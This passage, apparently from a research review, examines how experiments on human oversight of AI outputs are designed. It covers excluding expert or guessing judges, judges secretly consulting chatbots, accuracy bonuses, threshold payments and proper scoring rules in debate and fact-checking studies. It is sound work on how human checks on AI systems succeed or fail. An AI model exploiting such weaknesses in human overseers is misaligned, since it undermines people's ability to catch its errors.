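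The exclusions follow from the sandwiching design, which needs participants who lack the relevant knowledge or time. Someone who scores 84% alone, when the model scores at most 66%, has little need for the model and is close to expert level, so their success would show only that experts can answer exam questions.

Even so, the exclusions probably made AI help look more valuable. The other four participants gained 18 points from it on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. If the excluded participants had gained nothing, the average gains for all five would have been about 15 and 23 points. Bowman and colleagues call the exclusions a real but unavoidable selection effect that makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. It would be safer to set a maximum score in advance and apply it to a separate screening test before anyone sees the main results.

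With one expert per group removed, the remaining participants still knew some of the answers. They averaged 57% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options earns 25%. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues and found that participants on MMLU were significantly less likely to be right when their conversation with the assistant went beyond one exchange. A replication showed the same pattern. Participants might therefore have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest. But harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove that participants used this strategy.

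A rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could have been enough. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, an average of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. If it did equally well on the 57% of questions that people didn't know, the strategy would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

This figure nearly matches the 75.4% that participants achieved with the assistant. The model probably did somewhat worse on the questions people found hard, so the match is partly luck. The same calculation for QuALITY gives about 72%, well below the actual 76.8%. Participants there used the assistant to find quotations they could check in the story, so they may have been verifying its answers.

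The Prolific study in *Confirmation bias* tested people who knew much less. Its questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and participants were right only 55% of the time before they consulted GPT-3.5 and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so these participants did not outperform it as those in Bowman and colleagues' experiment had. Showing some of them the model's arguments for both answers did not improve overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions where the model was wrong. The participants, model and questions all differed from the earlier experiment, so lack of knowledge may not fully explain the difference in results. But the result suggests that researchers studying overseers who know less than the AI system should check what their judges know about the questions, because the judges may still know a lot after outliers are removed.

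### Removing judges who look like guessers

Researchers sometimes exclude judges after an experiment is finished, as Kirchner and colleagues did with four people in their prover-verifier study. Keeping only judges who score significantly better than chance removes nearly all guessers, but it also removes many judges who have some skill.

Suppose each judge makes 200 judgments on a balanced set, and the researchers use a one-sided test at the 5% level to check whether the judge does better than guessing. A guesser gets 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. To pass, a judge needs at least 113 right, the lowest score that a guesser would reach less than 5% of the time. A judge whose true accuracy is 55% gets 110 right on average and fails about 64% of the time. With only 50 judgments, the same judge would fail much more often.

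| Judge's true accuracy | Chance of removal after 50 judgments | Chance of removal after 200 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 97% | 96% |
| 55% | 87% | 64% |
| 60% | 66% | 14% |
| 65% | 38% | under 1% |

The rule also inflates the scores of the judges who stay. In a large group where everyone's true accuracy is 55%, the 36% who pass the test after 200 judgments will average nearly 59%, because those who passed were luckier. If everyone were guessing, the few who passed would average about 58%.

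Removing apparent guessers can hide a real difference between formats. Suppose one group judges format A with a true accuracy of 55%, while another judges format B and can only guess, so its true accuracy is 50%. After the researchers remove the apparent guessers from each group, the five-point gap shrinks to about one point. Readers could still detect the difference from the number of removals, since 96% of format B's judges would be gone, but they couldn't if the paper reported only the final accuracies.

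Researchers can avoid inflating judges' measured accuracy by selecting judges on one set of outputs and testing them on another. They can also exclude people for reasons that do not depend on their verdicts, such as failing a comprehension test, and report results with and without the exclusions. Even then, screening out people who try hard but score 55% may remove the kind of reader the experiment was supposed to study.

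### Judges who secretly use AI tools

When judges paste the question into a chatbot, the experiment partly tests the chatbot. If a share h of judges do this and ignore the format in front of them, a true gap of G points between two formats will appear as (1 − h)G. If 30% do it, for example, a ten-point gap shrinks to seven. Overall accuracy moves towards the chatbot's, which may be higher or lower than the judges' own. If the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the system that wrote the outputs, these judges will also accept more wrong outputs.

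The best-known early estimate of language model use among crowd workers comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, in which Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. From keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated about 30%. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. These figures are a poor guide to how many judges use AI now, because chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023 and workers have less reason to use one for a quick verdict than for a page of writing.

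Chatbot use is also harder to detect in verdicts than in summaries, because a click on "correct" or "incorrect" leaves no text for a classifier to examine. Asking for written explanations gives researchers text to check, but it may also help cheats pass the screening. Khan and colleagues selected their judges on agreement and explanation quality, and judges who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other and submit well-written explanations.

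Hidden AI use would probably not have helped the human judges much, since the experiments ran between November 2023 and January 2024. AI judges that saw only the question and answers scored 48%, and those that read the debates scored 76%, well below the human judges' 88%. A researcher repeating the experiment today could not assume the same of hidden AI use, because current models are much stronger and might find the stories online.

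The Upwork study in *Confirmation bias* took stricter preventive measures by banning generative AI in its instructions and having participants record their screens while they researched each question. The 106 participants spent about 20 minutes on each of 48 questions, which comes to around 1,700 hours of video. Recordings should deter casual use, but they don't show AI use on a phone.

To tell people from AI systems, the researchers gave the Prolific participants a puzzle about moving blocks around a grid, which they had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. A puzzle like this stops working once models can solve it, and it can't catch someone who solves it alone and then asks a chatbot for the verdicts.

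## Do accuracy bonuses make judges more accurate?

An accuracy bonus, meaning extra pay that depends on how often the judge is right, can motivate people to try harder, but it can't give them skills they lack. It should therefore help only if judges aren't already trying their hardest and have time to do more. The experiments fit this fairly well. In the most direct test, a bonus barely changed the overall accuracy of people checking factual claims. In another experiment, where anyone patient enough could find the answer, people accepted fewer of an AI system's mistakes when more money depended on their accuracy.

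### When a bonus is worth the extra work

Suppose a judge can either give a quick verdict or spend longer checking. If only money matters, checking is worthwhile when

gain in the chance of being right × bonus > cost of the extra time

For example, if one more minute raises a judge's accuracy from 65% to 80%, and the judge values time at $15 an hour, the minute costs the judge 25 cents. To make the extra effort worthwhile, the bonus must exceed 0.25 / 0.15, or about $1.67 per correct answer. Few studies pay close to that much. At 5 cents per correct answer, the same improvement earns the judge less than a cent on average, which is worth about two seconds of their time.

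Even without a bonus, judges may check answers carefully because they find the task interesting, want to do a good job, or worry that the researchers will reject careless work. Judges paid by the hour also lose no money by taking an extra minute. The more effort judges already make for these reasons, the less a bonus can add.

If extra time doesn't improve judges' accuracy, a bonus won't either, however large it is. A bonus would probably not have helped the non-programmers in the NYU code pilots, who didn't know which words in a program were worth searching for. A bonus also can't help much when the experimenters set a tight time limit, such as the 90 seconds that judges had in the single-turn debate experiment.

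The same inequality shows how a bonus could affect a comparison of output formats. A careful check might take 30 seconds in format A and two minutes in format B, and raise accuracy from 65% to 80% in both. At $15 an hour, checking would then be worthwhile for a bonus above $0.83 in format A and $3.33 in format B.

| Bonus per correct verdict (invented example) | Format A | Format B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
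| None | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| $1 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| $4 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

A researcher who paid $1 would conclude that format A is much easier to check, while one who paid nothing or $4 would see no difference. Real judges value their time differently and would not all switch at the same point, so the changes would be more gradual. But readers would still need to know the size of the bonus to interpret a result.

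### A bonus for checking facts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked Prolific workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The workers could search the web, and the researchers compared the workers' ratings with those of trained fact-checkers. The bonus results cover 280 difficult sentences on which an AI fact-checking system had low confidence in its verdict.

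One group of workers had no AI help, a second saw the system's search results and selected quotations, and a third also saw its reasoning and verdicts. The researchers then repeated all three conditions with new workers and a bonus. Workers who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right would receive extra pay equal to their hourly rate.

| What workers saw | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
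|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Slightly lower |

None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.302 for the workers without AI help). The comparison without AI help is the cleanest because its two versions ran at the same time. The bonus versions with AI help ran a week later than the originals, and Jain and colleagues note that workers' performance can vary from week to week.

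The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Jain and colleagues don't report how many people worked for the bonus, but their main conditions had 72 workers on average, each rating about 36 sentences. Judging by the published estimate and its standard error, the bonus could plausibly have done anything from lowering unaided workers' accuracy by about 3 percentage points to raising it by about 8.

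The one hint of a benefit was on the sentences that the AI system got wrong, where the accuracy of unaided workers rose from 61.4% without the bonus to 67.1% with it (p = 0.049). These workers never saw the system's verdicts, so its errors could not have misled them, but the sentences it got wrong were also harder for people. The system got roughly 60% of the 280 sentences right, and the overall figures imply that the bonus group did about one point worse on those. A bonus could plausibly help most on hard items, where people might otherwise give up early. However, this was one of many comparisons, and a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence of a benefit.

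The bonus did make people slower, by about the same amount in each condition. They may have checked more carefully without getting much better at the task, but the payment rule also gave them a reason to complete fewer ratings. Someone with a true accuracy of 67% who completes 14 ratings, about an hour's work in this experiment, has an 11% chance of getting at least 80% right. If they stop after six, the chance rises to 36%, because they need only five correct answers. (The actual chances were probably somewhat higher, because workers also rated easier sentences outside the set of 280.) We don't know whether anyone thought of this, but because of this incentive, slower work is not clear evidence of better checking.

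The bonus did not noticeably keep workers from trusting the AI system too much. Among workers with the bonus, those who could see the system's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on the sentences it had got wrong than those with no AI help.

The bonus may have narrowed the gap in accuracy between formats, but chance could easily have produced this change. Search results and quotations improved accuracy by 6 points without the bonus and by 3.5 points with it, and only the first improvement was statistically significant. Jain and colleagues conclude that the bonus reduced the benefit of AI help, which is plausible because better motivated workers might find the evidence themselves. But a significant result in one comparison and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the two effects differ. Based on the published estimates, the difference between them is slightly smaller than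 its own standard error.

### A bonus for solving mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found a clearer effect in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They argue that people who accept an AI system's mistakes have often decided that checking isn't worth the effort, since accepting an answer takes almost none. They therefore expect people to check more when checking becomes easier or when a correct answer is worth more.

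To test the second prediction, they gave 114 Prolific workers large 50-by-50 mazes, each with four possible exits. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Half of the workers saw only the suggestion. The other half also saw the proposed route highlighted on the maze, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. Each worker earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

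The researchers measured overreliance (the false acceptance rate), which is the share of the system's wrong suggestions that people accepted. It was lower with the 50-cent bonus, by an estimated 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). These figures are on the scale of their statistical model, not percentage points. If the scale is log-odds, as the paper's other estimates suggest, a difference of 0.93 would reduce an overreliance rate of 50% to about 28%.

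Highlighting the route had a much larger effect, estimated at 2.47 on the same scale, which would reduce a rate of 50% to about 8%. So in this experiment, making errors easier to see did more than paying people 50 times as much to find them. In an earlier experiment, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, and they received no bonus. The sample is tiny, but the result is what the effort model predicts when checking takes almost no effort.

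The model also helps explain why a 50-cent bonus was enough to matter. A worker who always accepts the suggestion is right 80% of the time, so a perfect check would add 20 percentage points, which is worth 10 cents with the 50-cent bonus. At the standard pay of $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, that would justify about 30 seconds of checking. The lower bonus would justify less than one second. Half a minute might not be enough to solve a large maze from scratch, but it could well be enough to follow a highlighted route and look for a broken wall.

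This evidence is limited because each worker saw only about two wrong suggestions at each bonus level. The researchers also tested only the effect on overreliance, so the result doesn't show how often the higher bonus made people reject a correct suggestion. And some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, while people checking a long series of factual claims may not enjoy the task.

### Why the results may differ

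The most likely reason is that effort helps more with a maze than with a factual claim. A patient person can trace the route and be nearly certain of the answer. Someone checking a claim may search longer and only find more pages that repeat a mistake, or may misunderstand a good source. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* checked at length and, on average, still grew more confident in wrong answers. If judges like these are already working hard, a bonus can do little to make them more accurate.

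The studies also differed in how they paid people. Jain and colleagues paid by the hour and told workers to put quality before quantity, so workers lost no money by taking longer, even without a bonus. Vasconcelos and colleagues normally paid a fixed amount, which rewards finishing quickly.

The maze experiment's design was also likely to produce a large effect. Everyone worked under both bonuses, and Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge a payment relative to others they have seen. A worker who had just earned 50 cents per maze might have stopped trying when the bonus dropped to 1 cent. Part of the difference could therefore come from unusually low effort in the 1-cent half. If so, the experiment would overstate what a bonus adds to ordinary pay. In the fact-checking experiment, each person worked only with a bonus or only without one.

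These differences make the two results compatible, but some tension remains. Jain and colleagues looked specifically for a reduction in overreliance among workers who saw the AI system's verdicts, and did not find one. Testing whether the task explains the different results would require an experiment with the same bonus on both tasks.

Older research on pay found similar results. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people's pay depended on their performance. The most common result was no effect on average performance. Higher incentives often did improve performance, typically in judgment tasks where more effort helps. People's skills and the demands of the task affected performance about as much as incentives did, and also influenced whether incentives worked.

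Camerer and Hogarth also found that higher pay usually reduced the variation in performance, even when the average stayed the same. This could help a verification experiment, because less variation between judges makes it easier to detect a difference between formats. The finding may also mean that bonuses work partly by discouraging carelessness. If so, they should add less when researchers have already screened out careless judges.

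In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) ran randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk to learn when and why bonuses for good work help. They found that bonuses improved quality on some tasks, and that on those tasks the exact standard required to earn one made little difference.

Other experiments on Mechanical Turk found that raising the pay for each task, regardless of how well it is done, led people to do more work but did not make the work better. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than workers who earned less. Higher pay may still be fair, and it may attract better judges, but there is little reason to expect it to make the same judges more accurate.

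### Bonuses for passing a threshold

A researcher can pay judges for each correct verdict, or pay a lump sum to those who reach a target accuracy. With a lump sum, the researcher can set the target higher than the accuracy judges would get by always agreeing with the AI system.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), Mechanical Turk workers decided whether each of 50 reviews of beers or books was mostly positive or negative. Most workers had help from an AI system. The researchers chose the reviews so that the system was right on 84% of them, close to the accuracy of people working alone. Workers earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents if their accuracy exceeded 90% or $1 if it exceeded 95%.

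A worker who copied every recommendation would get 42 reviews right and earn $2.10, with no lump sum. To exceed 90% accuracy and earn the lump sum, they would need 46 correct answers, so they would have to catch at least four of the system's eight mistakes without adding errors of their own. Those four extra correct answers would earn them 70 cents including the lump sum, or 17.5 cents each. The lump sum therefore more than tripled the pay for catching the system's errors, provided that the worker caught enough of them.

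That proviso matters a lot for weaker judges. The table shows the chance of getting at least 46 out of 50 right, assuming the answers are independent.

| Judge's true accuracy | Chance of exceeding 90% |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 2% |
| 84% | 8% |
| 89% | 34% |
| 94% | 82% |

Improving from 84% to 89% accuracy raises a judge's chance of earning the lump sum by 26 percentage points, but improving from 75% to 80% raises it by less than 2. A high threshold mainly motivates people who are already close to it, so it may increase the differences between good and poor judges. It can also stop motivating judges partway through the task. The workers in this experiment could see their accuracy as they went along, and anyone who had made five mistakes could no longer exceed 90%, although the 5-cent payments still gave them some reason to keep trying.

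The same researchers set the thresholds differently for 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI system was right on 65% of these questions. Workers earned 30 cents per correct answer, plus extra payments of $1, $2 and $3 for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy. Someone who copied every AI answer would pass the first two thresholds but would have to do better than the system to reach the third.

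These payments included a bonus for beating the AI system, but they did not prevent overreliance on it. When the system was wrong about a beer review or a logic question, workers were less accurate if they saw an explanation for its answer than if they saw only its answer and confidence. Within each task, every condition used the same payment scheme, so the experiment can't show whether overreliance would have been worse without the bonuses.

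### How researchers choose and report bonuses

Most studies do little to settle these questions, because they don't vary the pay and often report little about it. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from an AI system. These studies resemble verification experiments, since the workers usually had to decide whether to follow the system's advice.

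| What the paper mentions | Number of papers out of 97 |
|---|---|
| Base pay | 83 |
| A bonus | 52 |
| Both base pay and a bonus | 47 |
| Possible effects of the incentives on the results | 12 |
| How the researchers explained the incentives to participants | 5 |
| Nothing about incentives | 8 |

Researchers mostly chose pay and bonus amounts by rule of thumb. A few set base pay using the minimum wage or a platform's recommendation, but they rarely explained the size of a bonus. Many said they used incentives to make the experiment more like a real decision with something at stake. That is a reasonable aim, but it's hard to know whether a bonus of a dollar or two achieves it.

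Accuracy was the most common basis for a performance bonus. Some researchers paid judges for each correct answer, others paid for passing a threshold, and a few paid for stating confidence accurately. Other bonuses were for completing a task or depended partly on luck. In one experiment, the researchers picked one decision at random and paid $1 if it was correct. With 20 decisions, each correct one would be worth 5 cents on average, the same as a direct payment of 5 cents per correct answer, though people may respond differently to the two.

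Some studies also deducted money for mistakes. One paid 5 cents for a correct decision and took away 2 cents for an incorrect one. In the effort model, only the difference in pay between being right and being wrong matters, so this is equivalent to a 7-cent bonus. People often dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so the scheme could have a stronger effect than a 7-cent bonus. Kaur and colleagues warn that large penalties may discourage people from taking part.

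A bonus can influence only people who know about it and believe the offer. In one study that Kaur and colleagues describe, researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough work, but then paid everyone the bonus. The promise would have affected effort during the task, so someone who knows only the final payments would misunderstand the incentive.

Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers first decide what behaviour they want to encourage, then set fair base pay, design the bonus, ask participants what they thought of it, and consider how the bonus may have affected the results. They also provide a template for reporting the amounts paid and why. Their advice is mostly practical good sense, but they did not test whether following it makes participants more accurate.

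### Bonuses can change which errors judges make

A bonus can change judges' decisions without changing their overall accuracy. Suppose judges check equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, and they accept 40% of the wrong ones and reject 20% of the correct ones. Their accuracy is 70%. If a bonus makes them more suspicious, both rates might become 30%. Accuracy would still be 70%, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that the bonus did nothing.

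The opposite shift is likely when most of the outputs are correct, as they were in the maze and review experiments. If four outputs in five are correct, a judge who wants to be right as often as possible should reject an output for a suspicious feature only if that feature is more than four times as common in wrong outputs as in correct ones. If half the outputs are correct, the feature only has to be more common in wrong ones.

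Suppose judges on this unbalanced set start with false acceptance and false rejection rates of 20%, which gives them an accuracy of 80%. A bonus then encourages them to accept outputs when in doubt. They now falsely reject only 10% of correct outputs but falsely accept 60% of wrong ones. Their accuracy is still 80% because correct outputs are so much more common, but they miss three times as many errors, which would be a serious failure in an experiment about safety.

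Researchers can change this by paying different amounts for the two kinds of correct verdict. If a judge earns *a* for accepting a correct output and *r* for rejecting a wrong one, rejection pays better whenever the judge thinks the probability of an error is above

a / (a + r)

If a judge is paid the same for rejecting a wrong answer as for accepting a right one, they should reject any answer they think is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If catching an error pays three times as much, the threshold drops to 25%. Paying more for catching errors makes sense when a false acceptance would do more harm than a false rejection, but it will usually lower overall accuracy on a balanced set.

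For studies of AI advice, Kaur and colleagues suggest a stronger version that rewards people for being accurate when the AI system is wrong. That could work well when people have to find the right answer themselves, because they can't earn the money just by disagreeing with the system. It would fail if judges could only accept or reject outputs. With no payment for accepting correct outputs, *a* is zero, and the most profitable strategy is to reject everything without reading it.

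The fact-checking experiment doesn't show whether its bonus caused a shift of this kind, because Jain and colleagues divided their results by whether the AI fact-checker was right, not by whether the sentence was true. The fact-checker could be wrong by approving a false sentence or by faulting a true one, so judges who did better on its mistakes might have accepted fewer false sentences, rejected fewer true ones, or both. To tell these apart, a study of bonuses has to report each error rate separately for judges with and without the bonus.

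## How should judges be scored when they report their confidence?

A good scoring rule gives judges their highest average score when they report exactly how sure they are. Such rules are easy to write down, but judges often misunderstand them. In one experiment, people reported their beliefs less truthfully when they could see in numbers how the rule worked.

Researchers ask judges for a probability because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how sure the judge is. Suppose two judges are both right 80% of the time. One is about equally sure of every verdict, while the other is nearly certain about most and knows which are guesses. The second judge is more useful because someone else can recheck the guesses. Probabilities also show how often a judge is confidently wrong, the most dangerous mistake for an overseer. Michael and colleagues hoped that judges who could express doubt would at least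 not leave a confusing debate confident in the wrong answer.

Confidence reports are easiest to use when they are well calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues grouped final verdicts into 10-point bands of confidence and compared the confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts. The average gap was 11 points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. Good calibration isn't enough, though, because a judge who answers "50%" to every two-choice question is perfectly calibrated but no help. Similarly, the GPT-4 debates had the best calibration when the researchers counted reports from every round, apparently because so many reports were between 50% and 60%.

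### Linear, quadratic and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule is proper if judges cannot raise their average score by reporting anything other than their true belief. It is strictly proper if any other report would lower their average score.

The most obvious way to score confidence rewards exaggeration. Under this linear rule, the score is the probability that the judge gave to the answer that turns out to be true. A judge who is 70% sure and reports 70% scores 0.7 when right and 0.3 when wrong, for an average of 0.58. The same judge would average 0.70 by reporting 100%.

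A quadratic score, 1 − (1 − p)², removes the advantage. Reporting 70% now earns 0.91 when the judge is right and 0.51 when wrong, which averages 0.79, while reporting 100% still averages 0.70. The logarithmic score, log₂ p, is also strictly proper and has a maximum of 0.

| Report by a judge who is 70% sure | Average linear score | Average quadratic score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
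| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.88 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 | −1.10 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | Minus infinity |

For a judge whose true belief is q and who reports r for the same answer, the average quadratic score works out as

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals q. A practical weakness is that a report 10 points off adds only 0.01 to the penalty, so a judge has little incentive to report their exact confidence rather than a rough estimate of it.

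The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more than the quadratic score does. In the human debates, judges who reported at least 95% confidence in a verdict were right 88% of the time. A judge with that record would average −0.53 under the logarithmic score by reporting 88%, and −0.81 by reporting 99%. Under the quadratic score, the difference would be about 0.01.

### A score that charges for extra rounds

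Michael and colleagues gave each judge the score

log₂ p − 0.05t

where t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the session. Without the second term, a judge could keep asking for quotations until they had seen most of the story, and the experiment would no longer test people who know less than the debaters. Because the deduction doesn't depend on the final report, the rule is still strictly proper.

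The researchers chose 0.05 so that even a small improvement would repay another round. A judge who is 90% sure, and reports it, expects to score

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.469

At 92%, the expected score is −0.402. The gain of 0.067 is larger than the charge of 0.05. The break-even point is about 91.5%.

The calculation is slightly too simple, because a judge can't count on becoming more confident. Someone who knew that the next round would raise their confidence to 92% should already be 92% sure. The judge can expect the round to settle some of the doubt, but can't be sure in which direction. For example, it might raise confidence to 95% four times in five and lower it to 70% the fifth time, which averages 90%. The expected score after that round is −0.405, so the round would still be worthwhile. An undecided judge, starting at 50%, needs to expect a larger shift, about 13 points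 in either direction.

Judges still stopped too early. In 25% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. In another 8%, the judge switched sides and stopped at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. Together these are only about eight debates, but the pattern is plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that their scoring didn't account for the time and effort another round takes. They propose making judges wait one more round after the opening or after a change of mind, or increasing the reward for being right.

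The reward for scoring well was weak. The score determined a judge's place on a leaderboard but not their pay, since the researchers paid everyone by the hour. Some people care a lot about leaderboards and others hardly at all, so the rule could have affected judges very differently.

Overconfidence may be another reason for stopping early. A judge who feels 99% sure expects to gain at most 0.08 from further evidence, even if it settles the question. If judges who feel that sure are right 88% of the time, the possible gain is 0.81. An overconfident judge would therefore follow the incentives correctly and still stop too soon. The experiment can't distinguish overconfidence from reluctance to do more work.

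The average scores show how much judges lose by being confidently wrong. A judge who reported 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, although they were right in 74% of those consultancies. If they had reported 74% confidence in their answer every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalties for extra rounds. Those penalties account for at most about 0.2 of the −1.24, so most of the remaining shortfall must come from confidence that didn't match accuracy.

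### Judges who thought maximum confidence was best

The practice score that confused judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues was quadratic. Many judges concluded that they should always report the highest confidence available, which would have been right under a linear score.

The mistake was understandable. After any correct verdict, a more confident report would have scored higher, so judges were penalized for exaggerating only when their verdict was wrong. The practice questions were also easy. If a judge is right 90% of the time, always reporting 95% instead of 90% worsens the score by an average of just 0.0025 per question, which someone learning from that feedback would hardly notice.

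After the screening phase, the researchers removed the score from the interface and just told judges to aim for good calibration. They also had everyone complete a calibration training game from the forecasting site Metaculus, which took one to two hours and was paid at the normal hourly rate. In the main experiment, judges were well calibrated overall, and better calibrated in debate than in consultancy. Judges also remained more accurate in debate when the researchers counted only verdicts above a confidence threshold, whichever threshold they chose.

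This is encouraging for plain instructions and practice, but nobody judged the main questions without the game, so the experiment doesn't show how much the game helped. Judges chose their confidence in steps of 5 points and could not answer 50%. The interface also capped reported confidence at 95%, which limits the harm from overconfidence even if judges are no better calibrated.

### Paying judges to admit doubt

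A simpler approach is to offer a few levels of confidence with a fixed payment for each. In their single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues had not asked workers how confident they were, so workers had no way to report that they were guessing. They earned 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so guessing between the two options brought an average bonus of 20 cents.

In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues had judges report their confidence on a slider with seven positions. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three on each side meant slight, moderate or complete confidence in the answer on that side. The researchers changed the payments after judges in early rounds were more confident than expected. The table gives both payment schemes and the range of beliefs for which each position earns the most on average.

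| Position | First scheme: right / wrong | Best if the judge is | Second scheme: right / wrong | Best if the judge is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 15 cents either way | Under 57% sure | 20 cents either way | Under 71% sure |
| Slight | +30 / −5 cents | 57% to 63% sure | +35 / −17 cents | 71% to 76% sure |
| Moderate | +45 / −30 cents | 63% to 67% sure | +40 / −33 cents | 76% to 81% sure |
| Complete | +60 / −60 cents | Over 67% sure | +45 / −55 cents | Over 81% sure |

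Each scheme works like a coarse proper scoring rule, because a judge who wants the most money should pick the position that matches their belief. But the labels are misleading, because under the first scheme a judge who was 70% sure and one who was 99% sure should both have reported complete confidence.

Abstentions rose from 7–8% of judgments under the first scheme to 20–26% under the second, depending on the condition and the stage of the debate. Wrong verdicts fell from 17–21% to 13–14%, and correct ones fell from 72–75% to 61–67%. The payments were probably not the only cause. Several judges had said in a survey that they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick an answer, so the researchers also told them that knowing when to abstain was part of the task and that abstaining often would not disqualify them.

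### Does it help to explain the rule?

When the usual quadratic score determines pay, in theory it rewards honesty only if judges care about their average earnings and don't mind risk. A cautious judge may move their reports towards 50%, because their pay then depends less on which answer is right. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, the economists Hossain and Okui solved this in theory by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report truthfully, whatever their attitude to risk. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that both versions still assume that money is worth the same to a person in either outcome.

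Economists adopted the rule widely, including for tasks similar to verification. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), for example, people rated the chance that a message was truthful and earned points under the same quadratic formula.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to the rule as the theory predicts. They told students the chance that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that chance, so the correct report was known and the students had no evidence to interpret. The prize was $8. In the full-information version, the students learned that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning, and saw the exact chances of winning for any report they were considering.

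For a student who has just learned that the chance of red is 80%, the possible reports look like this:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. That looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue. The mistake lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, which costs 8 cents in expected winnings.

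In *Belief Elicitation*, an earlier version of the paper, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) found that more than 40% of students' reports were false and that only 15% of students were consistently truthful. The false reports tended towards 50%. When the researchers kept the same payments but withheld the numbers, false reports were much rarer and had no consistent direction. In another version, students gradually learned the numbers from feedback after each round. At first they were about as truthful as students without the numbers, but by the end they were about as untruthful as students who had the numbers from the start.

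Danz and colleagues also gave some students a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. This removed the pull towards 50%, so part of the problem was difficulty with the arithmetic, but false reports remained common. Other students chose directly among the pairs of chances, without being asked about their beliefs, and most still failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance. This is good evidence that the payments themselves drew people towards 50%.

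Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias, but data from the same students can't show that other people would behave the same way. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found a pull towards the middle in a different task. People understood that outcomes were evenly spread over a range but still reported too narrow a spread. The researchers ruled out the payment rule as the cause and suggest that people have a habit of reporting near the centre. Such a habit can't explain the urn results on its own, because the bias disappeared when the numbers were removed, but it could add to the bias in other experiments.

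It isn't clear how far the urn results apply to judges of AI answers. Michael and colleagues showed judges the score they would receive if either answer were correct, which is the kind of information that made the students less truthful. In human debates, their judges were underconfident when they reported less than 90%, as we would expect if reports were pulled towards the middle, but overconfident above that. Unlike the students, these judges had no prize at stake and had to form a belief from conflicting arguments before reporting it.

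### Simply asking

A researcher could avoid these problems by paying a flat fee and asking people how sure they are. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared this approach with two incentive schemes. One was the binarized rule. In the other, a random draw decided whether the person bet on the event or on a lottery with known odds. Both schemes required significantly more mental effort than the flat fee. A research centre's summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, concludes that the schemes' theoretical advantages don't always produce better data.

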